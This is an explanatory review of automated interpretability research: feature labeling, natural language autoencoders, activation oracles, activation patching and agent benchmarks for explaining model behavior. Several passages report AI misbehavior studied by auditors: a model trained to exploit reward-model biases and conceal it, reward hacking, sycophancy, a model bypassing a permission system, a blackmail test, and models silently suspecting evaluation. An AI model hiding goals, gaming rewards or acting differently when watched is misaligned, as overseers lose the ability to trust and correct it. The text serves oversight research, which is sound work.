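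They also had a language model propose hundreds of other features that might influence the system, such as mathematical complexity. For each of the 289 features that passed a check, they divided the pairs by whether the feature was more prominent in the winning or the losing idea. Accuracy averaged 81.3 percent when the feature was more prominent in the winner and 68.5 percent when it was more prominent in the loser. The system therefore relied somewhat on such features, but it usually picked the winner even when they were more prominent in the loser. The same test would work for explanations once experiments have confirmed or refuted enough candidates.

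### Choosing good experiments

Someone can be good at choosing experiments without being good at judging which explanation is true. A mechanic who swaps parts in a sensible order may repair a car quickly and still be wrong about why it broke down. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data. The tested model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out on one graphics processor. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time.

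Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compare a model with that attempt at the final score of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach that score / hours the model needed

If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

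This is strong evidence that the best models can decide what to try next, at least when the goal is to improve a number. It is much weaker evidence that they understand their results, because the score depends on the final product and not on any explanation of why it worked. Models could also do well without new ideas. Another model classified 540 of the submissions and found that every component already existed in the literature, although most of the stronger submissions combined or adapted known methods.

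An explainer agent has no score that shows how close it is to the true cause. Jaffe and Sherburn created a similar situation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, and the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Still, the result suggests that part of the models' advantage depends on clear feedback.

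Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when only the random seed changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation. An explainer agent that also skipped this step could mistake a chance drop in the behavior's frequency for a real effect, even after choosing an excellent edit to the prompt, and rank the wrong candidate first.

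## Finding candidate causes inside the model

The candidates discussed so far came mostly from reading the target model's transcripts. An explainer that can also read the model's activations may find causes that the transcripts don't show, such as the early signs of Russian in the vodka prompt. Activations are numbers, so a tool has to put them into words first. The oldest of these tools label one neuron or feature at a time. Newer ones describe a whole activation in free text or answer questions about it.

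### Labeling a neuron or feature

A neuron is a single unit of the network that produces one number, its activation, at each token. To label a neuron, researchers run a large collection of text through the target model and record the neuron's activations. They then show an explainer the excerpts with the highest activations, and the explainer writes a short label, such as "names of alcoholic drinks". Researchers label features the same way. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common variation in which the explainer sees excerpts from the whole range of activations, including weak ones.

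To check the label, a second model reads only the label and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. Researchers call this simulating the neuron. The label's score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here i runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose a neuron reads a five-token sentence, and a simulator predicts its activations from two rival labels (the numbers are invented):

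| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "alcoholic drinks" | Predicted from "drinks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| vodka | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| with | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| juice | 2 | 0 | 10 |

For the first label, the real activations and the predictions both average 2. The top of the fraction is 60 and the bottom is √(48 × 80), or about 62, so the score is 0.97. The second label scores 0.79 because it leads the simulator to predict a strong response to "juice". Predicting 10 where the real value is 8 does not in itself lower the score, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

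Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller, older model. Only about 1,700 of the labels, or 0.6 percent, scored 0.8 or higher. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later researchers mostly label the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Millions of these features are now public, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that the main difficulty has shifted from finding features to describing them accurately.

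### What a high score can hide

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, and the neurons responded to only 64 percent of those words. They also searched a large body of text for passages that the neurons responded to, and only 50 percent of those fit the labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" but did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

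Among these 300 labels, the original score did not predict performance on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten excerpts, five in which the neuron was highly active and five chosen at random. The label's mistake can lower the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5 percent, so the label will usually get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years it names.

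A label can also correctly describe what a neuron responds to even if the neuron has no effect on the output. To test for an effect, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts like "The year after 2023 is", which it reliably completes correctly. They then replaced the value of a neuron labeled "years" with its value from a prompt about another year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied. The information may be spread over so many neurons that changing one makes no difference, but in that case a label on one neuron is still a poor explanation of the answer.

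Another objection is that a high score is evidence that the label fits the feature, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained models with those on models whose weights were random, and the usual automatic scores did not separate the two groups. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it, so some of its features will respond mainly to one word, and a label naming that word would be accurate.

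A feature's effect on the output matters most to an explainer. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. In its example, a feature responds to "cat" and "kitten", and amplifying it makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The label "cats" alone would not help anyone explain why the model's writing had become more affectionate.

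### Agents that refine labels and search for features

An agent can improve a feature's label by testing it on new text. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not. The agent runs them through the target model, scores the label in seven ways, and uses the weakest scores to decide how to revise it. One feature's first label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but after testing, the agent found that the feature responds to informal French. If two quite different labels do about equally well, the agent reports both, because the feature may respond to more than one thing.

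The overall evidence for refinement is weaker than this example suggests. For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked up to four refined labels against a single original. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80 percent of the time. A refined label ranked first for 79 percent of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet, and only 64 percent with GPT-4o mini, where the original did better than chance would predict. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original.

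A developer investigating a behavior usually doesn't know which feature to label. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the feature that represents a given concept among 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B. For each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, the agent writes passages, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. It has to rule out lookalikes, such as a feature that responds to English text about Portuguese. The researchers then score the submitted feature from 0 to 100 on selectivity and steering. Selectivity is how well the feature separates the concept from other text. Steering is how much more the model writes about the concept when they add the feature's direction to the model's activations.

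| | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by experts | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that respond to a concept but were far behind at finding ones that steer what the model writes. The steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they could measure activations but couldn't try steering during the search, while some of the expert features came from public collections of features known to steer well. But Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed a sensible comparison and then misread the measurements, which better access would not fix.

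### Describing a whole activation

Feature labels can describe only what the autoencoder has a feature for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this limit with the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that described the vodka prompt as translated Russian. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activation. A good description should contain enough information for the reconstructor to succeed.

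The two models train together. In each round, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations. The reconstructor learns from these descriptions paired with the true activations, as in ordinary supervised training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the recreated activation is to the original. If h is the real activation, ĥ the recreated one and h̄ the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

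fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Always guessing the average activation would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text, and penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of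 the words.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether a description matters to the model's behavior. In the poetry case, Opus 4.6 was going to end its couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the end of the first line to refer to a mouse and replaced "carrot" with "cheese". They turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the change worked only about half the time and some of the resulting lines were odd. This experiment gives good evidence that the planned rhyme was a cause of the line, but a developer who only reads descriptions doesn't get this evidence.

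### Details that the descriptions invent

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare many claims from the descriptions with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. More training did not make false claims less common.

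Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true, so researchers give them more weight. Another check is to delete a claim from the description and measure how much worse the reconstructor does. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the measure is too noisy to settle any single claim. The evidence for both checks comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. We don't know whether the checks work for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims an explainer would want the tool for.

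### What the descriptions add to an audit

The strongest evidence for NLAs as a source of hypotheses is the audit with the planted behavior, in which agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when they could search only the pretraining data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose pretraining data included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Later training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An agent succeeded if it found that the target exploited what it had learned were known flaws in reward models.

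Agents that could only chat with the target and use an NLA sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that linked this to "known reward model biases". NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because a simple search quickly found the documents there. Feature labels did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

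Two choices probably made the task easier for the NLA. The researchers trained it at the layer (a stage of the model's computation) where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and a developer investigating a new model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules gave it too little. The change seems reasonable, but it favors tools that produce such evidence. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that the agents found.

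NLAs may be most useful for finding causes that the model never writes down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions they flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. When they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, as expected if the measure tracks suspicion. These results support the claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test, but they don't show that the suspicion changed its behavior.

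Reading these descriptions is also slow. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone has to choose which tokens to describe, which is difficult without a hypothesis. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the NLA described only 50 random tokens, which seldom fell in the relevant part of a long response.

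### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. The prompt to the oracle contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. At each placeholder, the target's activation v changes the oracle's own activation h to

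h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

which gives the added part the same length as h. The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. It answers questions about hidden instructions to the target ("What is the assistant's tone?"), answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words that came before or after.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues then tested their oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Given activations from a harmless exchange, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that reads activations. Prompting alone can also extract secrets, for example by having the model complete a user message that begins "The secret is", and it did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret in the study.

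An oracle has to be asked a question, and the question can suggest an answer. If a developer asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may answer yes only because the idea is plausible. An NLA describes the model's internal state without being asked a question, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a reference to Russian in its description stronger evidence. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated, made-up story about a memorable brand name. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against the effect of option order by asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and then asking again with the options reversed.

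A correct answer is also hard to interpret. The oracle may have worked out from the activations what the text was and then answered as any reader of the text would, without detecting anything about the model's own processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies for oracles' weaknesses. A negative answer may mean little too. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuning can cause an oracle to miss particular concepts that the activations contain. The oracles in the 2025 study never learned to express uncertainty, so they often gave a wrong answer when they should have given none.

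Recent oracles can be good at recognizing kinds of behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that one oracle had an average AUC of 0.849 on five evaluations, where guessing gives 0.5. The evaluations include flattery of the user and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Different training data raised the score for reward hacking from 0.808 to 0.950 but lowered the other four. An oracle that is excellent on one kind of behavior may therefore be mediocre on another.

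### Do the tools help predict behavior?

Most of these successes come from models with planted behaviors, which AuditBench also tests. CHIVE, also led by Adam Karvonen, tested all three types of tool on behaviors nobody had planted. An AI predictor reads a transcript and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues had already made each edit and measured its effect, so they could score these probabilities.

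One predictor sees only the transcript. Each of the others can also use one tool up to five times before answering. The predictor with the oracle asks it a question about a chosen stretch of the transcript. The NLA describes the activation at each token the predictor picks, up to 32 per call. The sparse autoencoder gives the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their labels. The target models were Gemma-3-27B, with 1,294 claims, and Qwen3-8B, with 1,497. The table gives each predictor's AUC on the Gemma claims.

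| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With feature labels | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini-3.1-Pro much worse at predicting. None of the tools helped Opus 4.8 predict Qwen3-8B either.

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to make the tools work, but nothing they tried produced any uplift. For Gemma-3-27B with Opus 4.8 as the predictor, they varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. They had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of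 every token, so that it couldn't pick the wrong tokens to inspect. They also repeated the test on all 4,433 Gemma claims, including those they had filtered out as vague or unreliable, and on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning turned on.

### Why the descriptions did not help

The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on 16 percent of the claims where the edit had an effect and 10 percent of those where it didn't. More than four-fifths of these changes were toward "no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on claims where the edit had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on the rest.

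In one case from an earlier run, the NLA helped the predictor correct its explanation of a mistake by Gemma. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The code was an artifact of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a finished program, and the predictor assumed that the surrounding decompiler output had caused the error. But the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorized an association between the code and compiler optimization. The predictor raised its probability that Gemma would make the same mistake on the snippet alone from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did make it.

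In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers. The predictor therefore lowered its probability that changing the default would affect the behavior, from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, the change eliminated the behavior.

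The descriptions in both cases named relevant content, but the predictor had to infer what caused what. This was typical. For 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior, Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model look for any NLA description stating that the edited part of the prompt caused the behavior. It found one for only 3 of the 479, or 0.6 percent. When the judge read the descriptions at every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, the figure rose only to 1.2 percent.

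Vaguer clues were common but added little predictive value beyond the transcript. A second judge, without access to the results of the edits, found at least one supporting clue for 47 percent of the claims where the edit mattered and 30 percent of those where it didn't. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier for such tools because the cause often stands out. A model trained to hide the word "tree" may represent trees in an unrelated conversation, and an auditor can notice the odd concept. In a natural behavior, the cause is usually already in the prompt, such as a parameter named "max", so finding "max" in the activations adds no new information. The predictor needs information linking the name to the error, which the tools rarely provide.

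It is unclear whether better tools could reveal these connections. If a connection is in the activations, better training or better use of the tools might reveal it. But it may instead be in the model's weights, which determine how one activation leads to the next. In that case, no description of a single activation could reveal it, and explaining circuits, which agents can now partly do, would be a more promising approach.

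In this test, the predictor may only read activations. If it could change them or edit the prompt, it could more or less run the experiment whose result it has to predict. The restriction rules out steering and swapping activations, which provide the best evidence about causes inside a model. It also means nobody knows how high a score is possible, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit.

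The result also covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal, and a developer who suspects such a cause can make the edit without reading activations. The tools would be more valuable when no edit can settle the question, for example when a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues see their result as a bad sign for those cases, since people don't yet have reason to trust a tool there if it adds nothing in the cases they can check. But explanations that cite the model's training earn no credit on the test, so the result does not contradict the audit or the Russian case.

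Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit new models, mainly as a source of hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and they plan to check future models in the same way for unspoken suspicion that they are being tested. They are skeptical of individual claims in the descriptions and suggest confirming hypotheses with other methods. For the misreported sum, they did this by tracing the connections between features. NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token during reinforcement learning, though sparse autoencoders might not.

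## Testing candidates with experiments

Explanations from tools that only read activations almost never included the cause of a behavior. Experiments give more direct evidence, because the explainer agent changes something and measures whether the behavior changes too. It can change the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, or change the activations while the model runs.

### Why Gemma misread randomNum

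Gemma-3-27B's mistake about randomNum(10, 2) shows how an investigation works. Gemma usually describes correctly how the function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, but then gives a range that contradicts these steps. In 26 of 30 responses, the range ended at or near max. Several candidates could explain this:

- Gemma relies on the parameter names, because "max" and "min" suggest a range from min to max.
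- Gemma can't work out the range of a function like this.
- The rest of the script, which animates rain, misleads it.
- Gemma sees that the names don't fit the code but is reluctant to point out a bug.
- Gemma learned a wrong description of this function from its training data.

CHIVE's agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else. The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The arithmetic was the same, so Gemma can probably do it, although some of the other 29 responses may have given no range at all, which CHIVE also counts as free of the error. The rain script was also unchanged, so it can't produce the error by itself.

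Reluctance and memory remain possible after this edit. The bug consists of names that don't fit the code, so renaming the parameters also removed the bug, and a tactful Gemma would have had nothing left to hide. Renaming also made the function look less like any version that Gemma might remember. Separating these candidates took further edits, which Karvonen and colleagues report in full:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
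|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| Only max changes, to a | 17% |
| Only min changes, to offset | 7% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
| max and min become range and offset | 20% |
| max and min become multiplier and offset | 10% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% |
| A comment explains what max and min do | 73% |

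The names "upper" and "lower" suggest bounds but differ from the original words. If Gemma were only reciting a memorized description, these names should have nearly eliminated the error, but it still appeared in 57 percent of responses, down from 87 percent. Chance doesn't easily explain a drop that large. Perhaps "upper" and "lower" suggest a range less strongly, or perhaps memory plays some part, a possibility the agent didn't consider in its report.

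With the names "multiplier" and "offset", which are meaningful but don't suggest bounds, the error nearly disappeared. So a descriptive name doesn't always mislead Gemma. These names also describe what each parameter does, which could help Gemma whatever the cause of the error. But the comment gave Gemma the same information while keeping the names max and min, and the error rate fell only to 73 percent, a drop that could be chance. The information was therefore not enough to overcome the misleading names.

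The rain script was irrelevant, since Gemma made the error just as often without it. When the user asked for bugs, the error fell from 26 responses to 13, about four standard errors, so the request clearly had an effect. It may have overcome some reluctance to point out a bug, or it may have made Gemma check its work more carefully. The agent therefore goes too far when it also lists reluctance as refuted, on the grounds that the error continued. Asking Gemma to double-check the range, without mentioning bugs, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

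The explanation based on names is well supported, and the error seems to depend on both names, since changing either one nearly removed it. The agent's report also ranks "range" and "offset" between the neutral names and those that suggest bounds, but this is less certain because their error rate differs from that of "multiplier" and "offset" by only three responses in 30.

### How CHIVE runs and checks an investigation

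The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in this case, uses the result of each edit to choose the next one. In the lighter version of the pipeline, it runs about 5 to 8 experiments instead of 10 to 15. Its final report gives the behavior's rate before and after each edit, including the edits that refuted a hypothesis. Recording refuted hypotheses lets readers check the agent's conclusions. Without the 43 percent figure, for example, they couldn't tell that the agent had dismissed reluctance too quickly.

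Next, a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. It reviews the yes-or-no question and checks whether each edit matches the agent's description and whether the experiments isolate the claimed cause. For the evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues average five scores per investigation and keep those with an average of at least 8. The judge is a separate instance of Opus 4.6, so it may miss the same problems as the agent.

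A thorough investigation costs $1.90 in model fees, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judging. The lighter version costs about $0.90. Karvonen and colleagues think a single judgment would probably be enough, which would save about $0.60 per thorough investigation. They also report successful investigations by Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

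An experiment that the judge approves can still be unsound. Before using claims from these investigations to evaluate interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues checked the edits further. They had an agent redo each edit from a description of its intent, such as "change the athlete to a musician", because an effect that depended on the exact wording of the first edit would probably not recur. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two prompts without seeing the result and flag any edit that changed more than one thing. Of 1,637 claims about Gemma, 204 failed when the edit was redone, and Sonnet flagged 139 of the remaining 1,433. A developer who acts on a single edit from an approved investigation should therefore expect a problem about one time in five.

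### Changing activations

Some explanations are about the model's internal state, which a prompt edit may not change cleanly. For example, Anthropic has reported that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it thought doing so was illegitimate. They recommend testing such claims by modifying the prompt or the activations, but warn that a change that isolates the supposed cause is often hard to design.

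Experiments on activations usually target one component of the model. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. In an ablation, researchers replace a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, run the rest of the model as usual, and see how the answer changes.

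The replacement value can be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt drawn at random. Zero is the easiest to use, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that it typically puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. The model may then fail because of the unfamiliar state, even if the component contributed little to the task.

Activation patching makes a more specific comparison, using two prompts that differ in one respect:

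1. Run the model on the second prompt and record the component's output.
2. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the component's output with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the answer moves toward the answer to the second prompt.

If m is some measure of the answer, such as how strongly the model prefers one word over another, then

patching effect = (m after patching − m on the first prompt) / (m on the second prompt − m on the first prompt)

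An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it changed the answer completely.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Suppose the model shows a behavior on one prompt but not on the other. Patching the component from the prompt without the behavior into the one with it tests whether the component is necessary. If it is, the behavior should break. Patching the other way tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, supports both tests.

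The choice of prompts also determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden. Patching between them will find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that represent "political leader", because those do the same thing on both prompts. Lipton's point about hidden contrasts applies here, because the second prompt determines which "rather than" question the experiment answers.

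### Agents that run these experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, an early agent of this kind, built on GPT-4V to study models that process images. MAIA writes small programs that create or edit images and measure how a neuron responds. For one neuron, the most activating images showed people in formal clothes, so MAIA's candidate explanations were facial expressions, chins and neckties. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response. MAIA's descriptions were often about as good as those of human experts, but people still had to steer it away from confirming its first idea and from drawing conclusions from too few images.

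*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduced HyVE in June 2026. HyVE applies a similar loop to circuits in language models. Researchers give it a circuit whose components they have already located, and it works out what each component does. In one example, a small model reads a sequence of letters and, after each letter, outputs the fraction of letters so far that are x. For c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3.

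HyVE first observed that one MLP layer produced nearly identical outputs for every letter except x, for which the output was very different. It then hypothesized that the layer marks whether a letter is x. To test this, it replaced the layer's output for an x with its output for a c. If the hypothesis was right, the model should then treat the x as a c, so the sequence above would give 0, 0, 0. The patching effect was 0.97, and 0.99 in the opposite direction. If the test had refuted the hypothesis, HyVE would have proposed another, up to three per component.

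The paper also introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small circuits with 163 labeled components. Researchers built the circuits from written programs, so they know what each component does, and then retrained the models to make their weights more realistic. HyVE gives each component one of five role labels, describes the component in words, and states the task the whole circuit performs. Two judge models score the descriptions and the task statements, and the lower score counts.

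| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task statements | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Qwen's 67 percent accuracy on role labels is barely better than a program could achieve without running any experiments. In this benchmark, three of the five labels apply only to MLP layers and the other two only to attention heads, so a program that gave every component the most common label for its type would be right 64 percent of the time. The descriptions are harder to get right, and even the best model's average score is only slightly above 0.5, the score for a "partially correct" description.

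Testing hypotheses helped less than one might expect. Removing HyVE's validation stage lowered the share of correct task statements by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. HyVE is also given examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and is told to trust them if they conflict with its findings about the components. A capable model can often work out the task from these examples alone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an agent designing its own experiments did about as well as a model that interpreted a fixed set of results.

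### Plans and code fail more often than hypotheses

Testing may add so little partly because the agents often test badly. On a sample of 17 components, a human reader judged that HyVE's hypothesis followed fully from its observations in 94 percent of cases for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, and 41 percent for Qwen. Two human raters scored the plans for testing the hypotheses on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters agreed only moderately about the plans, so small differences between models mean little.

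GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, while Claude wrote weaker tests that almost always ran. Many of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions off by one. Such mistakes should be easier to fix than poor scientific judgment, for example by providing better helper functions.

The paper concludes that strong models' hypotheses are usually sound and that validation is the main obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues similarly think that choosing between hypotheses deserves more attention than producing them. But a hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be false, so the 94 percent doesn't show how often the first hypothesis was right.

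The researchers also tested HyVE on a circuit that nobody had built on purpose. Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B uses it to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". HyVE had to explain 10 components, including 4 that look relevant but have little or no effect on the answer when removed. Claude described 8 correctly and 2 partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right, while Gemini got only 1 right and 2 partly right.

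Gemini's result is surprising because Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. On Llama, it often mistook correlation for causation. For example, the output of the last MLP layer points strongly toward the correct sum, but removing that layer lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 percent. The Llama test covers only one circuit with 10 components, so it is weak evidence of which model is best in general. It shows that a good score on small artificial circuits may not carry over to a real model.

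### How experiments mislead

Even a one-word edit may change two things at once. A user asked Gemma to write an introduction for the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma invented an elaborate story about the actor's secret charity. When the agent replaced "Crew" with "Fans", the charity disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to replacing a specific group of recipients with a vague one. But saying that a star gave fans more than they expected is also a common way to praise a performance, so the edit changed the most likely meaning of "gave" as well. This problem usually shows up when another edit aimed at the same cause has a different effect. If the charity story depends on a specific group of recipients, a headline about the star's neighbors should bring it back.

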